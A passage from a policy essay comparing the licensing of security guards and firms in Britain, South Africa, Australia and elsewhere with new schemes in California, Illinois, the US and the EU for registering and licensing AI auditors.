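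The official names of these schemes can be misleading. South Africa's register of guards is really a licence, because working unregistered there is an offence. Britain "approves" security firms, but this is a form of certification, since unapproved firms can trade freely. Whom a scheme covers also matters, because an authority that licenses only workers can't close a bad firm, and one that licenses only firms can't stop a bad guard from taking a job with a competitor.

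### Britain's licence for individuals

Britain licenses individual security workers and places few requirements on firms. Section 3 of the *Private Security Industry Act 2001* makes it an offence to do designated security work without a licence. The same Act created the Security Industry Authority (SIA), which issues the licences. In August 2026 the SIA reported that more than 450,000 people held over 510,000 licences. Some people hold several because there are separate categories for guarding property, working on the door of a club, protecting an individual, moving cash and watching CCTV.

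The SIA checks an applicant's identity and criminal record and requires an approved qualification. When the Home Office published its consultation paper, *Manchester Arena Inquiry* (2025), the licence cost £184 and most courses cost £220 to £350. The Home Office estimated guards' pay at £13.98 an hour, so a new guard would have to work about 29 to 38 hours to cover both. Licences last three years, and most front-line staff need refresher training to renew them.

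These checks suit the original purpose of the Act. According to the Home Office, its drafters wanted to remove criminals from the private security industry and introduce professional standards. A criminal record check is a sensible way to do the first, but it is a poor guide to whether a guard will notice a bomber or treat a drunk teenager decently. The system relies on a course lasting about a week for that.

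Most guards need a licence only if they work for a contractor. A shop's own guards don't need one, although door staff do, whoever employs them. The Home Office estimates that about 106,000 in-house staff have no licence. Their employers can request only a basic criminal record check, which leaves out "spent" convictions, meaning those old enough that people can usually keep them private. If the SIA revokes a contracted guard's licence, the guard can still take an in-house job doing much the same work.

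The directors, partners, managers and supervisors of a security firm need personal licences too. This requirement still leaves a gap, because someone who already holds a guard's licence can become a director without telling the SIA.

The firms themselves can choose whether to join the Approved Contractor Scheme, under which the SIA certifies firms that pass checks on quality and integrity. Rowe's *SIA business approval scheme* put membership at around 750 firms in 2024, while the Home Office counts roughly 7,000 in the industry. Members include most of the big companies, and the 85 largest account for about 65 per cent of the market. The scheme therefore covers most of the market but only about a tenth of the firms, and firms that expect to fail the checks have little reason to apply.

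Parliament told the SIA to monitor security businesses to protect the public, in section 1 of the *Private Security Industry Act 2001*, but did not create a company licence that the SIA could revoke. The SIA can prosecute, and it brought 25 cases in the year to September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Manchester Arena Inquiry Monitored Recommendations 7 and 8* (2025), an assessment of the options for reform. The courts imposed 12 fines, seven community sentences, four suspended prison sentences and two conditional orders. Only one case was against a security company, which was fined for supplying unlicensed guards.

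According to the consultation paper, the SIA can act only against individuals when a company fails. This is slightly overstated, since the SIA did prosecute one company. But the paper is right about the main weakness, because a fine for supplying unlicensed guards doesn't stop a firm from trading.

### The Manchester Arena attack

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena as a concert was ending. About 15 minutes earlier, a member of the public had reported the man to a young steward as suspicious. The steward later told a security guard, who tried to radio the control room but could not get through.

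The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2021), chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, examined security at the venue. Thorpe's *Manchester Arena inquiry highlights security failings* reported that Saunders held three bodies principally responsible for missed opportunities: the arena's operator, SMG; its security contractor, Showsec; and the British Transport Police.

The inquiry found that two security companies at the arena had broken the 2001 Act. One used unlicensed staff to check bags. Its head of training had raised the problem and the SIA had confirmed the practice was unlawful, but the company was still doing it on the night of the attack. The other had no licensed staff because it mistakenly believed it counted as an in-house employer. Breaches of the Act can carry a prison sentence, but Saunders thought these cases showed a "lack of effective enforcement measures".

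He also noticed that two people monitored the arena's CCTV but only one needed a licence, because the other worked in-house. He thought this odd and saw no persuasive reason to keep the exemption, but he didn't blame it for the failures that night. Training may have mattered more. In-house operators had asked their employer for it and not received it, whereas the licence course includes material on spotting someone who may be carrying a bomb.

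Wider licensing may therefore have helped, but nobody can show that it would have prevented the attack. The British Transport Police had professional training and public oversight, but none of its officers were in the foyer where the bomber waited.

Saunders recommended that the government consider licensing security contractors as well as their staff. Ministers refused in May 2023. Sims reported that Home Office minister Lord Sharpe said the government was not persuaded that any gain in safety would be proportionate to the extra regulation. The SIA, which had proposed the change itself, said it was disappointed, in a statement quoted in Professional Security's *Arena Inquiry on SIA, Home Office*.

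Much of the industry wanted more regulation than the ministers did. The trade publication Caterer Licensee reported that executives from over 70 companies and associations asked for firms to be licensed. Reputable firms have a commercial reason to want this, since rogue competitors undercut them by evading tax, exploiting workers and faking training. Some rogue firms also dissolve to escape their debts and reappear under another name, a practice known as phoenixing.

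A later government reopened the question in December 2025. The Home Office offered five options and preferred none: do nothing, tighten the duties on directors, promote a better voluntary scheme, license firms after light checks, or license them after full checks. The light checks cover identity and criminality, and the full checks add integrity, finances and competence.

The ministry roughly estimated that the light version would cost firms £21 million to £30 million over ten years, and the full version £40 million to £52 million. The central estimates average about £340 and £600 per firm per year, which is modest for a large contractor but might be noticeable for a very small one.

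The Home Office had already rejected two simpler ideas. The first was a register of firms with no checks on entry. It would have been cheap, and the SIA could have struck off firms that broke the rules, but a rogue firm could have joined and appeared to have the SIA's approval. The second was to license only firms that do counter-terrorism work, but it would have been hard to tell which firms were doing such work at any given time.

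As of July 2026, ministers had still not decided. The SIA's business plan (2026) includes a pilot of a replacement voluntary scheme in spring 2027, designed so that it could later become compulsory. It also includes 250 inspections of security businesses within the year. The inspections may do more for compliance than a new certificate would, since the bag-checkers' employer already knew it was breaking the law.

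### The tagging scandal

Two of the largest security companies in Britain, G4S and Serco, were accused of wrongly billing the government for work that the SIA does not license. From 2005 the government paid them to fit electronic tags to offenders in England and Wales and monitor their curfews. In July 2013 the justice secretary, Chris Grayling, told Parliament that the companies had charged for monitoring people who were back in prison, had left the country or had died. Contract managers in his ministry had found some of the billing problems in 2008, but the ministry had done little about them.

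Serco agreed to repay £68.5 million in 2013, and G4S agreed to repay £108.9 million in 2014. The Serious Fraud Office then brought related criminal cases accusing the companies of hiding their true profits from the ministry. Both cases ended in deferred prosecution agreements, in which a company accepts responsibility and pays a penalty while prosecutors suspend the charges. A Serco subsidiary paid a £19.2 million penalty and £3.7 million in costs in 2019, and a G4S subsidiary paid a £38.5 million penalty and £5.9 million in costs in 2020.

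No individual was convicted. The trial of two former Serco executives collapsed in 2021 because the Serious Fraud Office had failed to disclose evidence, and the office dropped its case against three former G4S executives in 2023. Later that year the Ministry of Justice gave Serco the main tagging contract again.

The client in this case was a government department with all the powers Bovens's test requires of a forum, but for years nobody there systematically compared the invoices with the work. Monitoring is particularly easy to overcharge for because, when nothing happens, the client sees the same result whether or not anyone was watching.

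Personal licences would have done little about this misconduct, which lay in contracts and accounts. Licensing the companies would have given the state another threat, but perhaps not a very credible one, because both companies also ran prisons. The government couldn't have barred them immediately without finding someone else to run those prisons.

### Countries that license firms too

South Africa's licensing rules cover much of what Britain's leave out. Under a 2001 law, the Private Security Industry Regulatory Authority registers firms as well as guards, including in-house guards. Applicants must have approved training and no recent conviction for a listed offence. The authority also enforces a code of conduct and can suspend or withdraw a firm's registration, a power the SIA lacks.

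South Africa also tried to keep the industry from controlling its regulator. Security companies had seats on an earlier board, but members of the present authority's council cannot have a financial interest in the industry. The industry still funds the authority through fees and levies, and licence fees also fund the SIA. This spares taxpayers the expense, but a regulator loses income when it strikes off a paying firm and may struggle to afford inspectors if firms don't pay.

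Registration is compulsory in South Africa, but inspectors still find unregistered guards and firms that pay less than the legal minimum wage. This is weak evidence against the law, because inspectors would find some illegal operators under any system, and would find more if they looked harder. Nobody appears to have measured whether guards behave better than they would have without the law.

Australia has had several rounds of reform, and all its states and territories eventually brought in licensing. *The Evolution of Security Industry Regulation in Australia* (2012), by the criminologists Tim Prenzler and Rick Sarre, traces how scandals exposed weak rules, state governments tightened them, and further scandals followed. One of the best-known cases was the death of cricketer David Hookes in 2004 after a confrontation with a hotel bouncer in Melbourne. A jury acquitted the bouncer of manslaughter,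 but the case increased pressure for stricter rules in Victoria.

Some of the later scandals involved the licensing system itself. In 2009 the anti-corruption commission of New South Wales reported on trainers who had supplied false certificates to people seeking security licences. When a licence depends on a certificate from a private trainer, someone has to oversee the trainer too. Britain has a similar problem, and the SIA plans to inspect training centres and check some applicants' qualifications.

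Subcontracting caused trouble in Australia too. When Victoria hired security companies to guard people in hotel quarantine in 2020, the company that received most of the work relied heavily on subcontractors. The virus escaped from two of the hotels and caused a deadly second wave. Licensing was never designed to test guards on infection control, and the officials who hired the main contractors had little idea who was working in the hotels.

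Prenzler and Sarre's account of the Australian pattern supports the view that governments fix the problems behind the last scandal and neglect those that will cause the next. But licensing also creates records and offences, so it can reveal misconduct that nobody would previously have recorded. A count of scandals before and after a reform can't separate these two explanations.

### A code for private military firms

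National licensing is harder to apply when the work crosses borders. On 16 September 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American company protecting US diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Iraq could not prosecute them, because an order from the former occupation authority gave contractors immunity from Iraqi law. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

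Iraq refused Blackwater an operating licence in 2009. A competitor, Triple Canopy, took over its work in Baghdad and hired many of its guards. The ban removed the company but had much less effect on which people worked as armed guards. This is the reverse of Britain's problem with phoenix firms.

In 2010, 58 companies signed an international code of conduct covering matters such as the use of force and staff vetting. Three years later, governments, companies and civil society groups set up the International Code of Conduct Association in Geneva to oversee it. The three groups have equal numbers of seats on its board, so the companies can't outvote the other two. The association certifies its members, monitors them and handles complaints, and it can suspend or expel a company.

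Expulsion matters mainly because some clients, including the US State Department, require membership for certain contracts. A company whose clients don't require it can stay out. Russia's Wagner Group, which had a far worse record than most members, never joined.

Private military companies came to use the British Security Industry Authority (SIA) licence for work in conflict zones, though Parliament had created it for domestic security work. White (2021), in *Performative Regulation in the Theatre of War*, calls this "licence stretching" and counts legitimation among its consequences. Clients could take the licence as a sign that the British state stood behind the guard, even though the SIA had no power to inspect his work in Iraq.

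*The Paradox of Security Regulation* makes a more general form of this argument. Governments want regulation to protect the public, but also to reassure people who dislike the idea of a market in public order. A licence can reassure them fairly well while doing little to protect the public.

### Who controls the licensing board

Regulation of guards is especially uneven in the United States, where they outnumber police officers by almost three to one, according to *Public Regulation of Private Security* (2018). Some states, such as Idaho and Wyoming, have no statewide licence for ordinary guards and leave the matter to cities. Florida licenses both people and businesses. Legislators justified this in the Florida Senate's *2005 Florida Statutes* (2005) by citing the danger of untrained people and unlicensed firms.

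The states also differ in who does the licensing. Some have specialised boards whose members include guards, security firm owners or police officers. Others use a general department, such as commerce or consumer affairs. Researchers can use this variation to look for *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

A security firm that helps write the entry rules is tempted to make them stricter, because it has already met the requirements or can arrange an exemption for existing firms, so the burden falls mainly on future competitors. *The occupations of regulators influence occupational regulation* (Meehan and Benson, 2015) examined whether licensing boards behave this way, using data on US states from 1991 to 2010. Entry requirements tended to be relatively strict where active private security personnel controlled licensing, and the patterns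 were generally different where the police or a general agency did.

The result fits the capture theory, but Meehan and Benson also discuss a more charitable explanation. People who work in security may know better than a commerce department what an untrained guard can get wrong. Causation could also run the other way, if legislators who wanted strict rules set up specialised boards to write them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures the rules, not whether they improved guards' conduct.

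Some evidence of capture comes from other occupations. *Barriers to Mobility* (2017), a report from the Archbridge Institute, a free-market think tank, cites research suggesting that licensing boards may adjust entry requirements to the number of potential applicants. A board concerned only with safety would have little reason to do that. The industry's support for company licensing in Britain deserves the same suspicion, although the complaints about rogue firms seem real and the SIA, not a board of practitioners, would make the decisions.

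### What researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest on entry to the industry. The Archbridge Institute describes an analysis of US states that found tighter licensing requirements for guards limited the number of new entrants. The John Locke Foundation's *Why thieves might want stricter licensing of security guards* (2017) reports a further finding that stricter licensing led to more property crime. Both organisations favour lighter regulation, so the argument itself is worth examining.

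Suppose a new training rule makes a town's guards better but cuts their number from 1,000 to 700. Anyone who hires a guard gets a better one, but the town may have less protection overall, depending on how much the training improves the guards and how many the rule drives away. *Does private security affect crime?* (Meehan and Benson, 2017) also used state licensing rules to study crime, but it examined whether private security reduces crime.

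These studies concern property crime. They don't show whether stricter licensing led guards to injure fewer people, lie less often or stop singling out teenagers. A rule could increase theft and still be worth having if it prevented enough violence by guards.

Evidence on training mostly shows that people attended. The Home Office's figures imply that a new British security guard takes a course of about 30 to 38 hours, and the SIA can count the certificates. But a certificate doesn't show that its holder remembers the course a year later, and the holder of a fraudulent one may never have attended.

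Complaint numbers are harder to interpret. Few people complain to outside bodies, so a low number is weak evidence of good conduct. The SIA is introducing a clearer online form for reporting concerns. If reports then go up, guards may be behaving worse, or the form may have made it easier to report them.

There appears to be no good evaluation of how the British system has affected conduct, even after two decades. The government's own *Security Industry Authority Review 2016/17* still had a chapter on whether the state should regulate the industry at all. In its 2025 assessment, the Home Office acknowledged having "no supporting evidence" for the expected benefits of licensing in-house staff. It estimated that licensing in-house CCTV operators and security guards would have a net cost of £187 million over ten years, but that figure leaves out the value of any improvement in safety, which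 the Home Office couldn't calculate.

Its plan for judging success is only partly reassuring. One target is for 90 per cent of in-house CCTV operators and guards to hold a licence within two years, which measures whether people obeyed the rule. Another is for the number of unfit staff identified and removed to rise every year, although that number should eventually fall if the policy works. The plan also includes public safety incidents involving in-house staff. This measure is closer to what matters, but the ministry would need a comparison group to know whether licensing had caused any change.

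The reform would make a comparison possible. Contracted guards already need licences and in-house guards don't, so researchers could record injuries, wrongful ejections and missed threats in both groups for a year or two before the change. If the in-house record improved more than the contracted one after the change, licensing would be a likely cause. In-house guards may work in different places, so the comparison would need some care.

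Studies of other occupations offer a method but only a partial answer. *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2026) estimates costs and benefits for firms in 38 occupations and draws on ratings data. Ratings can be useful when the customer receives the service, but they would be much less useful for studying guards, because the person thrown out of a shopping centre isn't the customer.

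### What carries over to AI

If a government decides to license AI evaluators, the British record is a reason to license firms as well as individuals. A regulator that licensed only testers could remove a dishonest one, but it couldn't use those licences to stop a firm from accepting terms, set by managers and AI companies, that make a serious test impossible. Iraq's experience with Blackwater suggests keeping some power over individuals too, because staff can move to other firms.

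The exemption for in-house guards also matters for AI because AI companies do much of their own monitoring. If the law covered only outside evaluators, a company could avoid it by doing the work in-house. In British security, the Home Office expects the opposite shift, since licensing in-house guards might lead some employers to hire contractors instead. In both cases, employers have a reason to choose the arrangement with fewer rules.

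The tagging scandal is the closest parallel for firms that monitor AI agents while they run. A month without reported violations may mean either that the agents behaved or that the monitor missed what they did. An inspector could stage harmless violations without warning the monitoring firm and count how many it reported. This would test the firm's work directly, unlike checks on its identity or its directors' criminal records.

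Choosing board members is harder in AI than in guarding. Many people who know how to test advanced models work for AI companies or for evaluators that depend on those companies for access. A rule like South Africa's, which excludes people with a financial interest, could leave a board without enough expertise. The equal division of seats used for private military firms might be a better model, though civil society groups would need money and technical staff to use their votes well.

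Britain has hundreds of thousands of licensed guards and could refuse many applicants without leaving its shops unprotected. Only a small number of groups can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so an entry rule that excluded two or three of them could noticeably reduce the amount of testing. The drawbacks of strict entry rules, already visible among guards, would probably be greater among AI evaluators.

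Vetting is also less useful for AI evaluators. Criminal record checks make sense for people who handle cash or restrain drunk customers, but an evaluator is more likely to fail because its test is badly designed, it has too little time, or it is reluctant to offend the company that gives it access. The SIA can specify a week of training in tasks that most people recognise as a guard's job, whereas AI auditing still lacks an agreed standard. A government that licensed AI evaluators now might check identities and qualifications because it knows how to check them, and AI companies could then present the licence as proof that a model was safe.

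## Registering and licensing AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of them, a step familiar to security regulators. SB 813 lets officials designate some of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs) for proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Illinois had already passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year. Later in September six AI companies promised the White House they would use outside auditors, and two members of Congress have drafted a national licensing scheme.

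None of these schemes has yet produced an approved auditor. On paper they differ most in who judges whether an auditor is fit for the work and who can stop a bad one.

| Scheme | Who judges an auditor fit | Who can remove one | What removal does | Must developers hire one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, California | Largely the auditor, who registers with a state agency | The agency, though accountants go before their own board | Bars the auditor from covered audits in California | No |
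| SB 813, California | The same agency | The same agency | Takes away the title of IVO | No |
| Illinois act | The developer, within general rules on competence | No state body | Does not arise | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Costs the auditor a client | Only by voluntary promise |
| Federal draft | A national centre | The same centre | Ends audits under the proposed law | Yes, twice a year |

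### California's register

AB 1405 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration therefore works as a licence, as it does for guards in South Africa.

An applicant supplies contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any certificates it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits its standard operating procedure, which must identify the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The agency publishes all this, except for trade secrets the auditor has removed. The Act sets no exam, minimum experience or criminal record check. Auditors must put competent people on each job, and the agency can adopt further professional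 standards. Unless it does, though, an incompetent firm could probably register by filling in the forms.

A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This would probably include checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires large developers to publish. Testing whether a model can write a computer virus is less clearly covered, because it tests the model rather than the controls around it. If such tests are not covered, METR and Apollo Research could do much of their best-known work without registering.

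In 2025 the definition included only audits that a state statute required, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) noted that no such requirement yet existed. The final wording can also apply to voluntary audits.

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must give its client a report that lists anything within the audit's scope that it failed to assess, and any serious gaps in its evidence or access. In the hypothetical dental clinic case, the evaluator would have had to report that it tested the model without the developer's added tools, if its work counted as a covered audit. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so the evaluator would have told only the developer, which already knew. The duty to keep supporting documents for ten years might help the clinic more, since a court could order the evaluator to produce them.

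Any individual can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate but doesn't have to, and it may strike an auditor off the register for a violation and refer it to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The clinic's owner could therefore complain without relying on a contract. However, the register lists auditors but not whom they have audited, so the owner would have to find out about the evaluator some other way.

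The Act gives the auditor's own staff more protection. Their employer can't stop them from reporting a breach of the Act to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or punish them for doing so. The testers in the clinic case had no such way to report what they knew.

The law treats accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on reports and independence. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the Act, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. The board is used to disciplining accountants but may struggle to judge whether somebody tested an AI agent properly. Large accounting firms could well take much of the compliance work, so these provisions may matter a good deal.

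Running the register could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. Fees cannot legally exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but they could come close. If 50 registered auditors split the full cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A big accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might stop doing covered audits unless the state paid part of the fee.

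### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 originally offered AI developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for submitting to private inspection. The March 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have protected the defendant from liability unless the misconduct was intentional.

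The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as near-total immunity and pointed out that it would protect businesses using a certified system as well as the developer. In its example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian, whose family would be unable to sue either the company or the developer.

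The government would have had little control over the certifiers. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier, could not have modified a certifier's plan, and would have relied on each certifier's audit of itself for evidence that it was independent. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care until the claimant produced evidence otherwise. This would have protected developers much less than immunity, since a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. The presumption would probably have hurt claimants most at the start of a case, before they could see the developer's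 records.

By June 2026 the presumption had gone as well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a quite different bill, under which a seven-member commission would have written two levels of standards. The lower level covered compliance with state law, and the higher one was for systems that went well beyond it. The committee also added a sentence, kept in the final Act, about lawsuits over harm from an AI system. In such a lawsuit, an auditor's examination of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

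The enacted law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the two levels. Instead, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension must include misleading statements in audit reports, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. Each IVO must also send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

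The final rule on lawsuits is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, wanted from the beginning. They argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard, so no special defence was needed. A jury in the clinic's case could hear about both the clean report and the missing tools. The rule concerns people who develop, modify or use AI, so it leaves open whether the clinic could sue the evaluator.

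Without the shield, a developer has much less reason to hire an IVO. SB 813 explicitly makes hiring one optional, and the agency must announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. The designation may still help an auditor win customers, especially if insurers or large buyers start asking for it. But an IVO that lost its designation could keep doing covered audits as long as it stayed on the AB 1405 register, so suspension is a fairly mild penalty.

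### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo audits but lets them choose the auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its audit rules apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, each must have a third party check every year whether it has complied with the Act. The main duty is to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

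The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one dental clinic falls far below this. The developer also sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. The law lists the topics the plan must cover but leaves the acceptable level of risk largely to the developer, so a company with a modest plan may pass an audit more easily than one with an ambitious plan.

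The enrolled bill from the Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. It gives no agency the job of approving or disqualifying auditors. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the penalties apply to the developer, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer hired an obviously unqualified auditor, the attorney general could argue that the developer had not obtained the required audit, but the auditor could still sell its services to other developers.

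These sums are small for the companies. Even a developer that only just reached the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue for a first violation. Lawmakers also amended the Act to prevent victims from suing under it, as Rewind 93.5 reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

Auditors must get all the material they reasonably need, without redactions. The developer then receives their report and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has 30 days to publish the redacted report with a summary and send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

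DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Act exempts unredacted copies from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to hold some. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit. Otherwise officials must rely on the developer's explanation of what it has removed, and will find it hard to tell whether that was a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

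Developers may also restrict note-taking and forbid auditors to copy or keep material. An auditor might then be unable to show later how it reached its conclusions. California, by contrast, will require registered auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years, which could make it hard for a firm to do one audit for both states.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 leaves almost everything about the auditor to the companies. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies would adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls worked, and have a board committee evaluate the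 auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described it as a continuation of self-regulation.

Trump told reporters that the signatories were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). This is a poor description of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list. Each company's auditor reports to that company's board, and none of the steps involves inspecting a competitor. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement, but because the accord is voluntary, they would have to rely mostly on persuasion to get a company to change its auditor.

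The accord does not define a qualified auditor. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm would presumably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap. She also thinks that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified for the whole job. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals are better at examining governance, controls and evidence.

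In early December, a White House task force met the companies and set a deadline for hiring external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline is 31 December 2026, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Because the auditors are due to be hired before the control standards are ready, a contract signed in December will have to either leave its scope open or fix it before anyone has settled what the controls should achieve.

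### Proposals for a full licence

The closest thing to a full American licensing scheme is a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications, review their audit results and suspend or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records.

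Under this draft, a single public body would know who the auditors were and what they had found, and could act on both. The Illinois law doesn't achieve this, and neither do the two Californian laws, under which audit reports go to the client. How well the arrangement worked would depend heavily on the centre's staff, who would also have to write voluntary standards and evaluate AI systems.

Obernolte followed the draft with the text of a bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, dated 22 July 2026, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation". The White House accord two months later still described legislation as something that "may make sense" over time. Illinois will let developers satisfy its law by following a federal one if officials find that the federal requirements, including independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent.

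Other states have been more tentative. According to DLA Piper, Virginia's SB 384 only requires officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible and what it would do. Ohio has considered an IVO bill, and Connecticut has considered a pilot programme. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group was due to report in November 2026, more than a year before the state's deadline for its IVO criteria.

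The European Union has a form of licensing for product inspectors, which its AI Act of 2024 extends to AI. National authorities designate *notified bodies*, usually private firms, to check products against EU rules. The authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation, and the European Commission can step in if they fail to act. Only a notified body may issue the certificates that some AI systems need before they go on sale. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems instead. The models behind general chatbots don't go to notified bodies, because the European AI Office supervises them and may appoint independent experts to help.

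Europe's experience with medical devices is a reason for caution, because officially designating an inspector did not stop a fraud. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm designated as a "notified body" to assess devices, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine a manufacturer's records, although they had to act on signs of trouble. In 2021 French appeal courts nevertheless held TÜV Rheinland liable to women with the implants.

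Britain has chosen to build the profession before regulating it. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a group of interested organisations to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills AI auditors need. It thought formal certification could follow. It also announced an £11 million fund for new auditing methods. Under this plan, nobody could stop a bad auditor from working, though it could lose the approval of its peers.

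### Standards first or auditors first

Business groups in California argued that the state was acting too early. The Business Software Alliance told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. The alliance preferred impact assessments, which companies typically write themselves.

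A year later the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the commission in SB 813 unless lawmakers amended it. The Chamber argued that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years, and that a commission of seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, added that states acting separately would produce conflicting best practices.

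These groups represent companies that auditors would inspect, and a long wait for standards might suit some of their members. Their argument is still serious, because an agency needs a standard to remove an auditor for bad work. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so an auditor can hardly breach that requirement where no standard exists. The agency could remove a firm for hiding a business interest or destroying records, but it would have the same trouble as the clinic's lawyers in showing that a two-week test was too short.

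Europe's timetable also supports the critics. The rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

Supporters of registration think that a profession has to exist before it can write good standards. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, told the Senate committee that AB 1405 would help auditors document and improve their practices. Oakland Privacy argued more modestly that companies facing their first audit need somewhere to look for an auditor. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813 a year later, complained that there were no reliable standards for deciding who was qualified to test advanced AI. It thought the lack of standards would become harder to defend as AI grew more capable.

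In a letter opposing AB 1405, several business groups gave supporters some help by saying that auditors should hold suitable credentials and face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for choosing auditors and holding them to account, which would make the immaturity of the field a reason to pass the bills.

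A register can be useful before there is a standard. Clients and competitors can compare the procedures that auditors publish, and the people who eventually write a standard could learn from reports of misconduct. But buyers may take registration as proof of quality. AB 1405 requires auditors to show their registration number in all their advertising, while the warning that the state doesn't endorse them appears on the agency's website, which customers will probably see less often.

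The critics got much of what they wanted in the final version of SB 813, which has no commission and requires the agency to align its criteria with existing professional ones where practicable. The agency will have to decide by January 2028 who qualifies as an expert in assessing AI risk, although the state has not decided how much risk is acceptable.

Some AI developers want to go further than either side in this dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed compulsory independent evaluation and suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models. None of the American laws described here lets a failed audit stop a release. If one did, a careless auditor could clear a dangerous model for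 release or keep a safe one off the market, which would considerably strengthen the case for licensing auditors.

### New York's hiring audits

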